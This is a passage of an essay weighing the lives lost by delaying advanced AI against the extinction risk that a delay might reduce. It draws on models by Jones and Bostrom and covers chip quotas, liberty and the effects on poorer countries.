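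Marc Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI at all will lead to deaths, and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". He says technology has made people richer for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. If that is right, the public, rather than technology companies, bears nearly all the loss when a useful technology is held back.

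A regulator who holds back a drug until the trials finish lets some patients die, but hardly anyone calls that murder, and the word is wrong for delaying AI too. Anyone who counts the deaths during a delay must also count the deaths that hurrying might cause. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 82 million deaths on average, which is more than the number of people who die worldwide in a year.

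Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes a careful case for speed. He points out that nearly every scenario in which AI kills everyone assumes an extraordinarily capable AI. An AI that could build molecular machines to wipe people out could also use them to cure ageing, so a large danger implies a large possible benefit. This is a good point, but the danger and the benefit are not quite symmetrical, because only the benefit requires the AI to be aligned.

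A commenter on *The costs of caution*, a forum post about deaths during a pause, argued that slowing the most capable general models might not delay medicine much if most medical progress comes from specialised tools. Barnett disagrees. He expects general-purpose AI workers to do far more for health than specialised tools, because medicine depends on the whole economy. For example, more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed an industry to supply liquid helium. He adds that general AI is dangerous because of this same usefulness, so removing the danger would also remove some of the benefit.

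### What one year of delay is worth

About 63 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people died in 2025, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023). Suppose that safe advanced AI would end all deaths and that only people now alive count.

1. Delaying AI by a year costs 63 million lives.
2. If the delay cuts the chance of extinction by *x*, it saves *x* × 8.2 billion lives on average.
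3. The two are equal when *x* = 63 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0077, or 0.77 percentage points.

The delay saves lives overall if it reduces the risk by more than that. The break-even figure falls quickly under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Break-even cut in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.77 |
| The same, but AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone | 0.6 |
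| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| AI would give each person it saves ten more years, and others have 40 years left on average | 0.19 |
| AI would prevent 8 million deaths a year | 0.10 |
| AI would end all deaths, and people born in the next 100 years also count | 0.29 |
| AI would end all deaths, and 10²³ future people also count | Practically zero |

According to the Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still*, 8 million people die each year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, good care could treat. Assuming that all deaths would end is extremely generous. New treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients, and if those steps limit how fast medicine advances, a year's delay in AI would delay medicine by less than a year.

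Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay for one point would not be. Both judgements fit the table's first row, since 630 million people would die in ten years at the 2025 death rate, and cutting the risk by one point would save only 82 million. In the earlier example, a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP delayed a dangerous ability by 3.5 years. If the same ability would have ended all deaths, the cap would have to cut the risk by 2.7 points to save as many lives as were lost during the delay.

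Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and how much of it a delay would remove. On the first row's assumptions, if the chance that AI causes extinction is below 0.77 per cent, a one-year delay could not break even if it removed all of the risk. If the chance is 10 per cent, the delay would need to remove only a thirteenth of it. Barnett thinks the chance is very low and that waiting would hardly change it.

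Barnett gives two reasons to doubt that counting future people settles the matter in favour of caution. The first is that AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth empty. He also doubts that anybody can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years, when experts cannot agree about the effects of a housing policy over 20 years. The first reason holds only if the lives of those AI systems would be worth about as much as human ones, which nobody knows. The second is stronger, but it applies much less to people born in the next century, and counting only them cuts the break-even figure by more than half.

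### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

The break-even example ignores money. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed extinction against economic growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption by *g*, which he sets at 10 per cent, and brings a chance δ that everyone dies. Society should continue as long as

*v* < *g* / δ

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists value a year of their life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. If δ is 1 per cent, *g*/δ is 10, so using AI is worth the risk at first. As people get richer, *v* rises because another 10 per cent matters less to them and they have more to lose. When *v* reaches 10, they should stop using AI.

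How soon society should stop using AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure as γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If δ, the annual risk of extinction from using AI, is 2 per cent, society should not start at all under any value of γ that Jones tried.

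His fuller model calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. It does the same for an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich at once, and for one that raises growth and halves the death rate, which would increase life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Faster growth | Infinite wealth | Faster growth and half the death rate |
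|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The answer depends mainly on γ and on whether AI would lengthen lives. Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher value. At a higher value, even infinite wealth would not justify much more than a 7 per cent risk, while doubling lifespans would justify more than 25 per cent. Andreessen's promise of material abundance is therefore a much weaker reason to hurry than his promise of cures.

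In this model, society cannot wait for AI to become safer, though Jones notes that waiting may be best. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include the option of pausing, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would disagree, because the second disaster would leave survivors who could recover.

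### How long to wait

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once is better for life expectancy than never launching it when

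(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. Almost nobody would take such a gamble, and Bostrom does not recommend it. He observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

His better model allows for waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate today, *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch and *r* for the rate at which the risk falls. Rearranged, his formula says to launch when the risk has fallen to

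(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table gives the best delay under this formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is best only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years.

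The death rate matters even more. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people an average of 40 years left if they are equally likely to die at any age. But most people die old, and only 0.77 per cent of the world's population died in 2025. His model therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At the 2025 rate, the delay the model supports rises from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the population is ageing.

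Bostrom's most elaborate model supports a different argument against restricting compute early. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first months after developers have a finished system to study. He therefore advises them to build the system quickly, then pause before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A limit on chips would slow the building stage, where he thinks a delay achieves least. But his plan needs developers to stop at the right moment, and he admits that any lead they have over rivals is only a few months. To enforce a late pause, a government would also need to know where the chips were, and setting up the monitoring could take years. Bostrom's advice is therefore a better argument against an early freeze than against preparing for a later one.

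Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says his paper leaves out important considerations. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these caveats are not enough of an excuse. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and assumes people care mainly about their own years of life. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. That seems reasonable before risking everybody's life, but a long restriction would also lead to deaths, and few people have agreed to that either.

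### The old and the young

Delay is worst for the people most likely to die while waiting. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, and a 40-year-old about 0.2 per cent. If the danger from AI falls by 10 per cent a year, then under Bostrom's rule an 80-year-old who cares only about living longer should accept a launch at any risk below about 32 per cent, while a 40-year-old with the same aim should keep waiting at any risk above about 1 per cent.

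Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch AI sooner, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time left. But many old people would rather protect their grandchildren than gamble for extra years of their own. He replies that the young also care about their parents, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. They cancel out less well if people not yet born also count, because those people have no interest in an early launch that might prevent their birth.

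### The price of computing

Gwern Branwen warned in *Slowing Moore's Law* that slowing the whole chip industry would act like a minimum price for computing. It would especially hurt cheap, low-power uses, such as the small processors inside household devices, and disrupt businesses that had planned on chips getting better for decades. This objection is strong against a plan like Anthony Berglas's, which covered every processor, but much weaker against a quota on AI chips enforced through packaging and memory, which would hardly affect phones and laptops. Such a quota might make ordinary computers cheaper, since the price of ordinary memory rose steeply in late 2025 as manufacturers moved production to memory for AI.

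A quota on chips would make AI more expensive to use as well as to train, because both require the same scarce chips. A hospital that runs a model to read scans, for example, would pay more. The quota would also enrich companies that already own large numbers of chips. Governments could prevent some of this by auctioning permits for new chips and spending the money on computing for hospitals and universities. A cap on the size of training runs would avoid most of the problem, because it would not limit the number of chips.

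### Power and liberty

Whoever licenses chips could favour friends and punish opponents. Bostrom fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and a small group could use it to seize power.

Supporters of a restriction can answer that very few companies control computing power even without licensing. Gwern cited a 2012 count in which 20 manufacturers could make an old generation of chips but only five could make the newest. Today TSMC dominates. An unrestricted race could also end with one company or government controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate far more power than any licensing office would.

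This answer is only partly convincing, because companies compete and none of them can forbid everyone else to own a computer, whereas a licensing authority could. The rules should therefore leave officials little to decide. A single cap on training runs that applied to everyone, including the military, would be safer than having officials approve each buyer.

Barnett objects to the coercion itself and starts from "a presumption of liberty". Most people share that presumption for choices that mainly affect the person making them, but training a model that might kill strangers is a different sort of choice. A three-year restriction threatens liberty much less than a thirty-year one, because a limit that falls as algorithms improve applies to people who own less and less computing power. In Bostrom's extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on home computers, and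 then nobody can control it.

### Poorer countries

Jones's model implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI. If γ is 2 and δ is 2 per cent, the average American should refuse to use AI at all. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they should want to use AI for more than five years and accept about a 10 per cent risk of extinction. People in poor countries also tend to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and Bostrom notes that their younger populations make up for only part of the difference.

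A rich country that slowed AI for its own safety could therefore impose the greatest sacrifice on people in poorer countries, who had no say in the decision. More expensive chips would add to that sacrifice, because poorer countries have less money to compete for them. But the model assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth, and the English textile workers of the 1810s did not. People in poor countries would also die if AI caused human extinction, and they have no say when American or Chinese companies decide to speed up AI development either.

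Many of the 8 million deaths that the Tony Blair Institute counts come from a lack of treatments that doctors elsewhere already use. Existing AI models could help, for example by advising overstretched clinics, and would remain legal under a cap on new training runs. A quota that made them more expensive to run would do more harm than such a cap. Governments that chose a quota could reserve some computing power for health care in poorer countries, which would barely weaken a policy meant to stop the largest training runs.
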